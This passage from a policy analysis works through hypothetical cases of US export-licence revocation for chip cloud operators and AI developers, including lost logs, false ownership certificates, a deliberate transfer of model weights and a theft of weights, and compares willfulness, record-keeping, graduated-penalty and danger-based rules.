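Two changes of fact would alter the result. If the operator's managers had discovered the loss in July and hidden it until an inspection in December, they could have willfully broken a duty to report it, and the operator could lose its licence under the first rule as well. If the affected customers together rented too little computing power to cross the threshold, and BIS had complete records showing that no other customer was restricted, the argument for revocation over bad records would be weak.

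### Case 3: the same logs after a warning

BIS replies to the operator's report with a written warning. The chief executive signs a letter promising to test the logging software every week, but nobody runs the tests. The following spring, the operator loses another six months of logs to the same fault.

The broken promise makes this a willful violation under the firearms standard. The chief executive knew what the company had to do and what could go wrong, and the company did nothing. ATF relied on similar evidence when it revoked the licence of PF Custom Guns, the gunsmith whose owner had promised to count stock annually but did not. BIS could also revoke the operator's licence under the record-keeping rule, without proving that the company was indifferent.

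The operator does better under graduated penalties than under the willfulness rule. It has had only one warning, so the next step would be a fine and perhaps a revocation order that takes effect if the operator misses another test. The willfulness rule protects holders from losing a licence over an honest mistake, but it doesn't guarantee them any intermediate steps before revocation if the violation was willful.

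Under the danger rule, BIS would suspend the licence until an auditor confirmed that the logs worked, because BIS can't see who is using the chips and has learned not to rely on the operator's promises.

If the operator had run the tests every week and a different fault had made them ineffective, its violation wouldn't be willful. If BIS had already fined it for a second loss of logs, this third loss could justify revocation even under graduated penalties. If the operator had 6,000 customers instead of 60, BIS would have more reason to revoke only part of the licence.

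### Case 4: a false certificate without proven diversion

A customer of the Malaysian operator rents 1,000 chips. Because he wants the commission, the operator's sales manager certifies that a Singaporean family owns the customer, although he knows the family has sold it to an offshore company whose owners nobody has identified. BIS finds no evidence that a restricted company has used the chips.

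Under the willfulness rule, the outcome depends mainly on whether the manager's knowledge counts as the company's. It probably does if he is a senior manager. If he is a junior salesman who deceived his superiors, and they audited his work, the company has a good defence. Under the record-keeping rule, BIS could still revoke the licence, because the false certificate concealed who controlled enough computing power to exceed the threshold.

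BIS's practice suggests a lighter penalty. Cadence kept its export privileges even though its staff had disguised a customer's identity. A regulator that treats revocation as a last resort would probably fine the Malaysian operator, impose a denial order but suspend it on strict conditions, and insist that the manager leave. If danger were the only ground for revocation, BIS would cut off the customer until it knew who the owner was, and would check the manager's other customers. The operator would keep its licence unless that check revealed a wider problem.

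DEA's treatment of false applications is the closest parallel, since DEA can refuse a registration over a false answer even if no drugs have gone missing. The January 2026 rule on H200 chips also relies on applicants' honesty. They must give BIS a list of intended remote users with links to China or seven other places, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). A company that knowingly left a user off that list would have deceived BIS, even if the user did no harm.

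An earlier warning would matter most under graduated penalties. If the operator were already under a suspended denial order, BIS could activate it, as it did when ZTE lied about disciplining its staff. Prompt disclosure would help the operator most under the willfulness rule, because it is hard to argue that a company shared a dishonest employee's intentions when it caught and reported him. Twenty false certificates from several salesmen would suggest that the company acted willfully, since senior managers would struggle to explain how they had missed them.

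### Case 5: a deliberate transfer of weights

An AI developer has a licence to keep the weights of its best model at a data centre in Norway. Its chief executive sends a copy to a business partner in Indonesia, knowing that the licence doesn't cover the transfer. The developer's records are perfect, including its record of the transfer.

All four rules lead to revocation. The violation is plainly willful, which is enough under the first two rules, and good records don't excuse it. A warning or fine can't bring the copy back, so a regulator that normally starts with light penalties should skip them here. BIS also has reason to fear that a chief executive who has knowingly sent one copy will send another, so it could withdraw the licence to prevent that danger. The closest comparison is firearms law, under which one willful violation is enough for revocation, although police can sometimes recover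 a gun, and a gun can't be copied the way model weights can.

Yet revocation does little about the harm in this case, because the partner keeps the weights and a developer that wanted to make only one transfer no longer needs the licence. A regulator would therefore also need large fines or criminal penalties, and would have to make them clear before the first transfer.

The four rules would no longer give the same result if the transfer did little harm. In 2025, BIS exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would have an incentive to divert them. If the licence still covered such a model, the regulator might choose a fine under graduated penalties and would have little reason to withdraw the licence on grounds of danger. It could still revoke the licence under the first two rules, because the chief executive knowingly broke its terms.

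The result could also differ if someone other than the licence holder made the transfer. According to ArentFox Schiff, an exporter sending H200 chips to a cloud operator must verify that the operator will not transfer weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users or without BIS's authorisation. If the operator does so anyway, the exporter may not have willfully broken any rule, but BIS might still need to stop further shipments to that operator.

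### Case 6: theft from a careful holder

Another developer keeps its weights at a licensed data centre in Norway. It has met every security condition, and it passed an audit in the spring. In the autumn, a foreign intelligence service tampers with a replacement part at a supplier's factory, uses it to enter the developer's machines and copies the weights. The developer discovers the theft and reports it the same day.

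The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, public cases of weight theft as of December 2025, but warns that security at some companies may not withstand sophisticated attackers. The developer in this example has committed no willful violation and its records are complete, so it keeps its licence under the first two rules. Under graduated penalties, BIS has no breach to punish, though it may add a condition about checking replacement parts.

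Under the danger rule, BIS would suspend the licence until the developer had removed the part and checked its other machines. This wouldn't recover the stolen weights, but it could stop the intruders from taking the next model too. The closest real example is the grounding of the 737 MAX, where many airlines shared the same problem. Other licence holders may share this one. If they use parts from the same supplier, BIS should suspend their licences too, even though nobody has stolen anything from them.

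BIS may already have a way to act quickly in such a case. According to Mondaq, its June letter to Anthropic relied partly on a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military-intelligence users will obtain an item. That power depends on the risk, not on the company's conduct. Mondaq calls it novel to apply the power to an AI model and access to that model.

An earlier warning could change the result under the other rules. If the supplier had told the developer in August that the part was unsafe, and the developer had installed it anyway, it might have willfully broken a licence condition to fix known weaknesses. BIS could then revoke the licence under the first two rules, and also under graduated penalties because ignoring the warning led to an irreversible loss. Hiding the theft for a month would be a willful breach of any duty to report it. If the developer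 had caught the intruders before they copied anything and replaced the part that day, BIS might not need to suspend the licence.
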